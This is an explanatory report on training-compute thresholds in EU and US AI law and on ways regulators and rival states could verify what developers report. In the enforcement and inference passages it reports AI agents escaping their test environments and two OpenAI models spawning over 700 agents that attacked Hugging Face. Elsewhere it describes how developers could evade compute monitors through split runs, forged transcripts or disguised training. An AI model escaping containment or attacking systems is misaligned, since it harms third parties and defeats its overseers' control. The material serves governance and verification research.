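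The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute before pre-training starts. A developer whose estimate is under the threshold must monitor its compute use and notify the Commission if the estimate rises above the threshold.

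Erben and colleagues examined when a developer can be said to know how much compute a training run will use. Twelve months before training, the developer may have only a rough design and a limit on available chips. Two to six weeks before training, after small-scale experiments, it has a tested architecture and a better estimate of compute. They recommend that the developer notify the regulator when it commits its resources to the final run, though they date that moment inconsistently, from a few days to four weeks before training. The regulator would then have a good estimate of compute but no model to test, so they suggest further reports after training and once the model is final.

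The estimate can also go out of date after release. The Commission treats everything from the start of the main pre-training run onwards as the same model, so the developer's later training counts towards the total. A model released at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the threshold after slightly more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further reinforcement learning. Some developers may therefore have to notify the Commission about a model that has been on sale for a year.

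A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP to modify a model that took 4 × 10²⁴. If it knows the original figure, its limit is 1.3 × 10²⁴ and it stays well below. If it doesn't, and the original model isn't classed as a systemic risk, its limit is 3.3 × 10²² and it uses about nine times that much. In this case, not knowing the original figure affects the result much more than any plausible error in measuring the company's own compute.

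### What a 30 per cent margin allows

Developers may estimate their compute by any method, so long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. Suppose a developer arrives at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure may be as high as

8 × 10²⁴ × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

in which case the developer has followed the guidelines and the model is over the threshold.

A 30 per cent error in a compute estimate can change whether a model appears to exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if the estimate is between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about one in seven would have an estimate in this range, and only some of those would be classified wrongly. The largest training runs exceeded this range years ago, and GPT-4, finished in 2022, was probably already above it. The error now matters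 mainly for smaller companies and for developers who train unusually efficiently.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP matters most for open models. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to send it to anyone, but must record it in technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to write that documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Below the threshold, they need only a copyright policy and a summary of training data, but crossing it subjects them to the full set of duties.

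The Commission wants notifications to give compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the permitted error is 30 per cent, the second digit carries almost no information. A reader could even mistake a figure of 9.8 × 10²⁴ in a developer's documentation for clear evidence that the model was below the threshold.

It is unclear whether a developer is protected if its honest estimate turns out to be wrong. The Act's presumption depends on the compute the developer used, not the amount it reported, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If a developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, its duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine it. A corrected estimate could therefore reveal months of past violations. A cautious developer near the threshold can avoid this by notifying anyway,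 or by planning a smaller run, such as 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute estimates near the threshold will probably err on the low side. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to choose the lowest utilisation it can defend, and the guidelines leave the choice to its best judgement, although it has to document its assumptions.

### Exceptions in both directions

The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model's reach counts as high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. Unlike a developer that failed to notify the Commission, the developer of a model classified this way has duties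 only from the day the Commission informs it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission's power to designate models makes the accuracy of the 8 × 10²⁴ estimate much less important. If the model turns out to be as capable as the leading ones, the Commission can designate it, whatever the exact number of operations. If it is far less capable, missing it does little harm. But the Commission has to notice the model first. The threshold makes developers notify the Commission before training, whereas designation depends on someone gathering evidence about a model whose developer had no such duty.

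A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence. It may use actual or forecast test results to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but it may not argue that its safety measures make the model harmless. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

This route should become easier over time for models just above the threshold, because the level of capability that the Commission considers "most advanced" can change. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses about a forty-fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Its developer would have a reasonable case unless the model performed much better than its compute suggests.

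### Operations, clusters and revenue in American law

*Training Compute Thresholds* is the title of both the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre and an earlier paper by Heim and Koessler (2024), subtitled *Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. Lennart Heim worked on both, so they are not independent. According to the earlier paper, companies planning to train a model above the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

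Under the order's second threshold, a company had to report any cluster in one data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, whether or not it trained anything with the cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The order didn't specify a number format, so whether a cluster was covered could depend on the format used to calculate its peak. Erben and colleagues describe xAI's Memphis site as the first to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. The chips' combined peak was 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 1 per cent below the threshold, and 2.0 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers, twice the threshold.

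California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, counts "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, although Heim and Koessler warn that developers could one day train with other kinds. California's total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data and has no equivalent of the EU's 30 per cent margin.

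Under California law, anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model is a "frontier developer" and has to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it has heavier duties, including publishing a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An error in the compute figure can therefore wrongly subject a developer to the law or exempt it.

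The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The second provision would have closed part of the gap the EU leaves by exempting the training of teacher models. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test.

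### What Europe has changed and enforced

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, but the rules for general-purpose models and systemic risk continued to apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a November summary for businesses, doesn't list a new compute threshold among the changes. Both summaries are by lawyers, so they are good but not conclusive evidence that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold still applied at the end of 2026.

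Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the original. This is probably a misprint, since the bulletin describes no revision. The Commission can change the guidelines more easily than the Act, so the 30 per cent margin and the 10²³ criterion are less secure than the 10²⁵ threshold.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. During the preceding year, developers were already supposed to notify the Commission of their most advanced models, and the Commission met them to discuss how they assessed and reduced risks.

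The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the Commission had asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release.

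On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. In the first months of enforcement, the Commission seems to have been more concerned with how developers controlled their models than with whether a model exceeded the threshold.

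### How many models a threshold covers

A threshold that covers too many models can defeat its purpose, because the regulator has limited staff to examine them. Erben and colleagues forecast the total number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their estimates across the three dates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A small specialist office might be able to examine 25 models, but certainly not 2,007.

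Epoch AI's search had found 33 such models by about the first half of 2025. That is already above the bottom of the forecast range, but it is a minimum, so it doesn't rule out the top. The number of companies that received the AI Office's requests, 30 or more, can't substitute for a count of models, since a provider of general-purpose models may have none above 10²⁵ FLOP or several. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which is a better basis for a count, though it can't include a model that nobody has declared or detected.

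Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they argue that 10²⁵ includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is an example. It took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better models have overtaken it, but its compute will be above the present threshold for as long as the threshold stays where it is. (Meta released it before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply.)

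However, 10²⁶ FLOP may have been too high for their purpose when they recommended it in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both were below 6.6 × 10²⁵, so the higher threshold would have excluded two of the leading models of the time. That threshold suits the end of 2026 better, assuming compute has kept growing. But if the largest training runs grow 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about a year and a half of growth, and then the regulator faces the same problem again.

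Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of capability should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch the most advanced models of the day should rise with their compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times a year and compute grows 4.5 times, a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would after two years be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first purpose and 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the second, almost 200 times as much. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours the second purpose.

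Erben and colleagues discuss the option of setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the reference, that gives 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate, and if it is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An error about one company's model would change the legal threshold for every other company. Companies could also influence the threshold by revealing or withholding their own figures. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, although their summary also suggests formal reviews twice a year.

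### Compute as a proxy for risk

According to Heim and Koessler's summary, Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. If training compute is a poor indicator of danger, measuring it better would not help.

They reply that she misjudges the purpose of thresholds. In their view, a compute threshold should be an initial filter that identifies which models regulators should examine and makes companies spend money on understanding the risks. Tests and risk assessments then determine which safety measures a model needs. The filter can be crude as long as it is cheap, difficult to evade and available early. They accept that some high-compute models pose little risk and that some low-compute models could be dangerous.

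DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence for Hooker's side. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and saw 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If post-training made up a fifth of the total, training R1 took about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. A 30 per cent error in this estimate would still leave R1 below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released six months before R1, is above the threshold because it used about nine times as much compute, yet it was far worse at mathematics.

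GPT-5 supports the reply that a compute threshold is a filter and doesn't have to rank models by capability. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many tasks, so ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order. Both were very probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, however, so the threshold covers both. Newer models make poor tests because hardly any of their developers publish compute figures.

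These cases show that the reply works much better when a threshold covers a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. A developer whose harmless model is covered has extra work and can then apply for an exception. If a dangerous model is missed, no inspection follows that could correct the mistake, unless the regulator has the power to designate models and finds this one. The EU has that power. Under SB 53, a model as capable as R1 and trained with the same compute would fall outside the definition of a frontier model.

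Heim and Koessler also weaken their own case by recommending that regulators count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the compute, and that remeasuring compute after every update is impractical. Yet they cite research in which improvements after pre-training raised performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With a 20-fold gain, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁵. A year later, Erben and colleagues counted post-training and acknowledged that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

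According to the same study, compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept their base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this, but the evidence they cite is the growth of training compute from 2018 to 2024, mostly before reasoning models. R1 and GPT-5 both look like partial examples. Spending on compute has continued to grow quickly since 2024, so companies haven't stopped scaling, but a model's total training compute is now a weaker indicator of what it can do.

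These model thresholds also leave out inference, the operations a model performs for its users. A reasoning model can give better answers by working longer on each question, and a company can run many copies of a model at once. ECO reports that in one of the incidents the Commission asked about, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The number of agents and their access to the internet mattered at least as much as the models' training compute. The filter was still partly effective, because the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models with systemic risk. But the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that selecting the right companies does not guarantee good information about them.

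### Spending, revenue and capability

| Basis of the threshold | Known before training? | Main source of error | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as a plan | Utilisation, and what counts | Efficient models and heavy use of inference |
| Spending on training | Yes, as a budget | The price assigned to each chip-hour | The same models, and more of them as prices fall |
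| Company revenue | Yes | Small if the accounts are audited | New companies that live on investment |
| Measured capability | No | The choice of tests, and leaked questions | Abilities that nobody tested |
| Number of users | No | Access through other companies' products | Models that a company uses only internally |

A spending threshold is mostly a compute threshold multiplied by a price. New York's legislature made this explicit by valuing compute at average market rates for cloud services, so that a company with its own chips couldn't report a lower cost. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the same run would cost less than $100 million after one year and about $26 million after five. As prices fall, a fixed spending threshold corresponds to more FLOP, so it still exempts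 small companies but also exempts increasingly capable models.

Revenue is the easiest of these to check, and it identifies companies that can afford the paperwork, but it does not measure anything about the model itself. A new laboratory with a billion dollars from investors could train a model the size of Grok 4 before it had any revenue. California avoids this problem by using revenue only to add duties for companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so such a laboratory would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

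Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, and Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests are a better proxy for risk than compute. But a regulator can't test a model before it exists, and by the time the regulator does test it, the developer may have been using it internally for months. They therefore propose using compute to choose which models to test and the results to determine what the developer has to do. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch widely used models that aren't the most advanced. The AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria.

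Using effective compute would adjust a threshold for better algorithms, but it would introduce a much larger measurement error. Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from the most capable models at 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. A developer that knew its physical compute to within 30 per cent could still be uncertain about its effective compute by a factor of several, and its own records could not settle whether its model was above the threshold.

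## Checking what developers report

A compute threshold works only if the reported compute figures are roughly accurate, and under the European and American laws those figures come from the developers. A developer could escape its duties by reporting less compute than it used or by not reporting a training run at all. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems because a regulator needs different evidence for each. It can check a declared figure against other records of the same run. To find an undeclared run, it first has to know who has enough chips to carry one out, and it may have no documents to start from. Nuclear inspectors have the same two tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

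| Method | Data | What a regulator can conclude | Who has to cooperate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two calculations | Parameters and tokens; chips, hours and utilisation | Whether the developer's figures fit together | The developer | Consistent falsehoods, undeclared runs |
| Energy records | Electricity used during training | A rough number of chip-hours | The developer or the data centre | Which model used the electricity |
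| Cloud billing | Chips rented, and for how long | A ceiling on the customer's compute | The cloud provider | How the customer divided it between models |
| Workload data | Chip activity, power, network traffic | Whether a job was probably training, and its rough size | The cloud provider | What the model learned, and from what data |
| Customer identification | Names, owners, payment details | Who could have trained a large model | Cloud providers | Whether they did, and anyone with their own chips |
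| Test scores | Answers to benchmark questions | Whether a declared figure looks too low | Nobody, if the model is on sale | Whether the developer is efficient or dishonest |
| Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge | That a report is false or missing | An employee | Whatever no employee reveals |

### Checks without access to the hardware

The easiest check is to ask the developer for both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They chose a high threshold because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a developer could under-report substantially without exceeding it. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as its chip records show, but reported parameter and token counts that imply only 6 × 10²⁴. The two figures are on opposite sides of the EU threshold, yet the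 gap is just over eightfold. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two estimates based on Meta's data were within 20 per cent of each other, so a regulator with full records could reasonably question a much smaller gap.

The regulator can make this comparison now, because the AI Act requires technical documentation to cover a model's design, training time, compute and energy consumption. But if a developer understates its tokens and its chip-hours by the same factor, the two estimates will still match. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing documents can't rule out fraud, and that direct proof would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

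Energy use offers a third estimate. The Amazon cluster described by Sastry and colleagues draws about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, so Llama's 30.84 million H100-hours would have used about 39 gigawatt-hours. A regulator who knew only the energy figure could work back to the chip-hours, assume 40 per cent utilisation, and get 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the regulator has to know what the meter covers. If it also covered cooling and other overheads, and these added 40 per cent, it would read 54 gigawatt-hours, and the same calculation would give 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

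An energy figure is independent evidence only if it comes from someone other than the developer. Since 2024, EU rules have required owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors on how cloud companies could help regulators. A regulator can't tell from a whole site's total how much energy one model used, so it would need more detailed records for the weeks of the training run.

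Test scores can help the regulator decide whose records to request. Erben and colleagues suggest using them for spot checks on models that developers declare to be well below the threshold. But a very efficient developer would look as if it had under-reported its compute. DeepSeek-R1 was unusually efficient, so a regulator who expected compute to match performance would have suspected DeepSeek, and only the details DeepSeek published could have removed the suspicion.

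Employees may know about falsified figures and undeclared runs. Under the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of violations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator consider whether staff at developers and cloud companies need further protection. But this is European law, and most leading developers are American. A regulator also can't rely on whistleblowers, because an absence of reports may mean either that there were no violations or that employees were afraid to report them.

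### What a cloud company can confirm

When a developer rents chips, the company that owns the chips keeps records of their use. Heim and his co-authors interviewed six cloud companies in late 2023 and early 2024 for *Governing Through the Cloud*. These companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. Customers can hardly alter those records. The companies also monitor power and network traffic to keep their machines running, and some monitor how busy each chip is. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

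Billing records show the most compute a customer could have used. Someone who rents 500 H100s for 90 days can do at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, even at the chips' 8-bit peak, so those chips alone can't have trained a model above the EU threshold. If the maximum is above the threshold, the records prove much less, because they don't show what the customer ran.

Providers also have to set the level for closer examination correctly. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates in a footnote that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but the hardware formula gives about 38,000. A provider that examined only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some that could cross the threshold.

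Activity data can narrow down what a customer did. Heim and his co-authors expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular traffic between the chips and little to or from outside. Researchers have trained programs to recognise jobs from such data, and one program told ten model designs apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. A 5 per cent error rate is also high when a mistake means reporting a customer to the government. At that rate, a provider that checked 1,000 innocent jobs would wrongly flag about 50. Heim and his co-authors therefore recommend that providers ask customers to declare what they are running and investigate when the program is unsure.

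To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers and the people who ultimately own them, as banks do. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made American providers identify foreign customers and report any that trained a very large model. A regulator could compare the large customers with the developers that had declared runs to it. The comparison would miss companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta.

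Heim and his co-authors warn that a cloud provider may have a stake in its customer's success, citing Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic. They want outside scrutiny where provider and developer are close partners or the same company. A provider that competes with its customer, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic, has less reason to cover for it, but the competition gives the customer more cause to worry about what the provider can observe.

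A developer could also divide a run among several providers so that none saw all of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that few companies could host part of a frontier run, and that a model with ten times the threshold's compute would need more than ten of them to keep each share below the threshold. This argument is good for the largest models but weak for one just above the threshold, which would need only two providers. To detect such a split, providers would have to pool information about their customers, which could breach confidentiality or competition law.

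The EU's main obstacle is legal. Erben and colleagues say that about three-quarters of data centres, and an even higher share of large AI clusters, are outside Europe. The Commission would need help from foreign governments to get records from those sites. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof.

### Chips that keep their own records

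Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that wouldn't depend on anyone's honesty about the amount of compute. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) It would work like this:

1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, pauses the chip and copies the model parameters in its memory. It calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and stores the hash where the developer can't change it. The developer keeps the copy.
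2. The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those parameters.
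5. A computer cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, repeats a few short stretches of the training. If the transcript is genuine, each stretch ends at nearly the same parameters as the developer's next checkpoint.
6. The same cluster uses the transcript to check the rules, including any limit on training compute. Inspectors learn the result without seeing the model or the data.

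One chip with an incriminating hash is enough, so inspectors can check a small sample. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want to detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. At full speed, the run would occupy about 3,900 chips for the whole period. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in that time. Each randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.67 per cent chance of holding evidence. For a 90 per cent chance of finding some, inspectors need to check s chips, where

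(1 − 0.0367)ˢ = 0.1, so s = ln 0.1 / ln 0.9633 ≈ 62.

Detection is hardest when the chips run at full speed, because the developer then needs the fewest chips. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would need about 9,600 chips, and checking 24 would be enough. But snapshots from before the run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to aim for a lower threshold and check more chips.

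Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to search the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The number grows with the world's computing power. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, from 20 million H100-equivalents to 60 million, the search will take about 460 inspectors. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would take about 46.

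### How much of this exists in 2026

The system needs chips with a permanent identity, firmware that runs only if the manufacturer has signed it, and a way for each chip to prove which firmware it is running. The firmware must also be able to interrupt the chip and read its memory. Some of these features are already on the market. Nvidia once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips, and the H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that can prove what software is running without revealing the data.

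The logging that Shavit's system needs is still missing. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was "not available yet", and the 2026 research on checking training is mainly about transcripts. Companies have also sold millions of chips without the necessary firmware. Shavit expected these older chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them, but until then they limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect.

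There has been more progress on checking transcripts. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to a set of checkpoints before a random draw decides which segments the checker will repeat. If a tenth of the segments were false, repeating 44 would find at least one with 99 per cent probability. The number of segments needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, so checking a run of 10,000 segments would take less than half a per cent of the original compute. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional repetition with quick tests of the model's behaviour. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report little extra work for the developer, but Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested.

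Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because tiny rounding differences between chips accumulate. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult when developers have optimised training for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts results within a tolerance that depends on the number format. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass, but not so loose that it helps a forger. Shavit found no provably secure method against a developer willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run.

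The growth of reinforcement learning makes this problem worse. One defence against forgery is to make the developer commit to its training data before training starts. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of that data during training, so the developer can't know it in advance. Shavit had no obvious solution to this.

### Estimating operations from electricity

A meter could give a figure without any transcript. One researcher tried this in 2026, first on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts, and then on two linked V100 chips. The jobs were imitations of language-model training with random tokens, so that a program could count the true number of operations. The basic estimate was

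FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − fixed overhead − energy for moving data) / energy per operation.

The researcher set the unknown constants using jobs whose operation counts were known, then tested the formula on other jobs. On the Jetson, 21 types of job kept the chip at least 80 per cent busy. In each of 200 random splits, the researcher used 14 of these types for calibration and 7 for testing. The average error was 4.5 per cent, but 59 per cent of the splits contained at least one job with an error above 10 per cent.

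The V100 experiment used 88 types of job, with ten recordings of each, and again used 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1 per cent with power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips as inputs, and 12.9 per cent with power alone. A small neural network using all three signals reduced the error to 10.4 per cent. The estimator was less accurate in further tests with jobs designed to mislead it.

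An error of 10 per cent would be well within the 30 per cent that the European Commission allows. But Meta trained Llama on up to 16,384 chips, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a cluster of that size. Calibrating the method also required running known jobs on the same chips, and the readings came from the chips' own sensors, which the operator controls.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) placed an external probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. The method identifies the type of work rather than its size. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering users, and trained a program to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including attempts to disguise it. The method depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted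 work.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on them. A single alarm is also too little data to estimate the rate reliably.

### What rival states would need

A domestic regulator can accept some doubt because it has other powers. It can question employees, compare a developer's accounts with its provider's, and fine a company that lied. It may also care only about models on its own market. The Commission, for example, has to make sure that nobody offers a model in the EU without the required notification, so a secret run starts to matter to the Commission when the model goes on sale and can be tested.

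Two rival governments have much less to rely on when checking each other's reports. The model each fears most may be one the other never releases. Shavit notes that a government could also make several companies take part in a secret training run. The developer, the cloud provider and the national regulator would then all have the same reason to lie, so matching records would be weak evidence. Whistleblowers would also risk more. Each government therefore needs evidence from equipment it can trust even if everyone on the other side is dishonest.

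*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellite surveillance, but only three include repeating declared training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could reliably control chips in known, monitored sites, because inspectors could shut down a site if they couldn't establish what it was doing. A company would be unlikely to accept a shutdown as a domestic regulator's routine response to doubtful paperwork. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not politics or law.

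They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models require less compute. They estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s can do 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so an agreement with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would also need human sources or complete records of chip sales. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a site of that size would need almost ten months to reach the limit, which gives other methods more time to find it.

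Scher and Thiergart (2025) also use compute limits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but as a substitute for evidence that a system is safe. They write that states might ideally approve dangerous systems based on such evidence, but that the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough. A compute limit is easier to verify, but complying with it doesn't make a model safe.

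### Confidentiality, cost and surveillance

Developers object that inspectors could steal their secrets. Shavit responds by proposing the trusted cluster, which reveals only whether a run passed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a data centre that records hashes of all data going in or out. A secure cluster could then repeat the work later without showing inspectors the content. The paper does not solve how to keep secret transmitters out of the building or how to build a verification cluster that neither side can corrupt.

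Cryptography could in theory remove the need for a trusted cluster by letting a developer prove that it followed the rules without revealing anything else. This is impractical for now because the proofs require too much computation. Baker and colleagues mention a rough estimate that they would multiply the compute needed by 500,000. Power readings are far less demanding, but researchers have used heat and power measurements to extract information about a model's parameters.

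Customers of foreign cloud companies also have reason to worry that their data could reach a foreign government. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. Heim and his co-authors suggest that among allies, a provider could report to the customer's own government. This wouldn't help between the US and China. It may work between the US and Europe, although the EU's highest court has already struck down two of their agreements on transferring personal data.

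The time and storage required depend on how often chips pause and how much data developers keep. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would comply much more readily if the system added 1 per cent to the cost of training than if it added 20 per cent, and warns that very strict checks could discourage states from joining an agreement. Strict rules in one country could also drive customers elsewhere. Heim and his co-authors propose common international rules, possibly with access to advanced chips as a reward for adopting them, but acknowledge that this could hurt the American chip industry.

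The broadest objection is that monitoring compute could become a way to monitor everyone who uses a computer. Supporters reply that only a few companies can train a frontier model, and that rules can exempt everyone else. Shavit deliberately leaves out consumer chips and calls the policing of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The argument that only a few companies need monitoring gets weaker as algorithms improve, because a government that lowers its compute threshold to keep track of equally capable models will have to monitor many more companies.

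## Measuring and tracking chips under export controls

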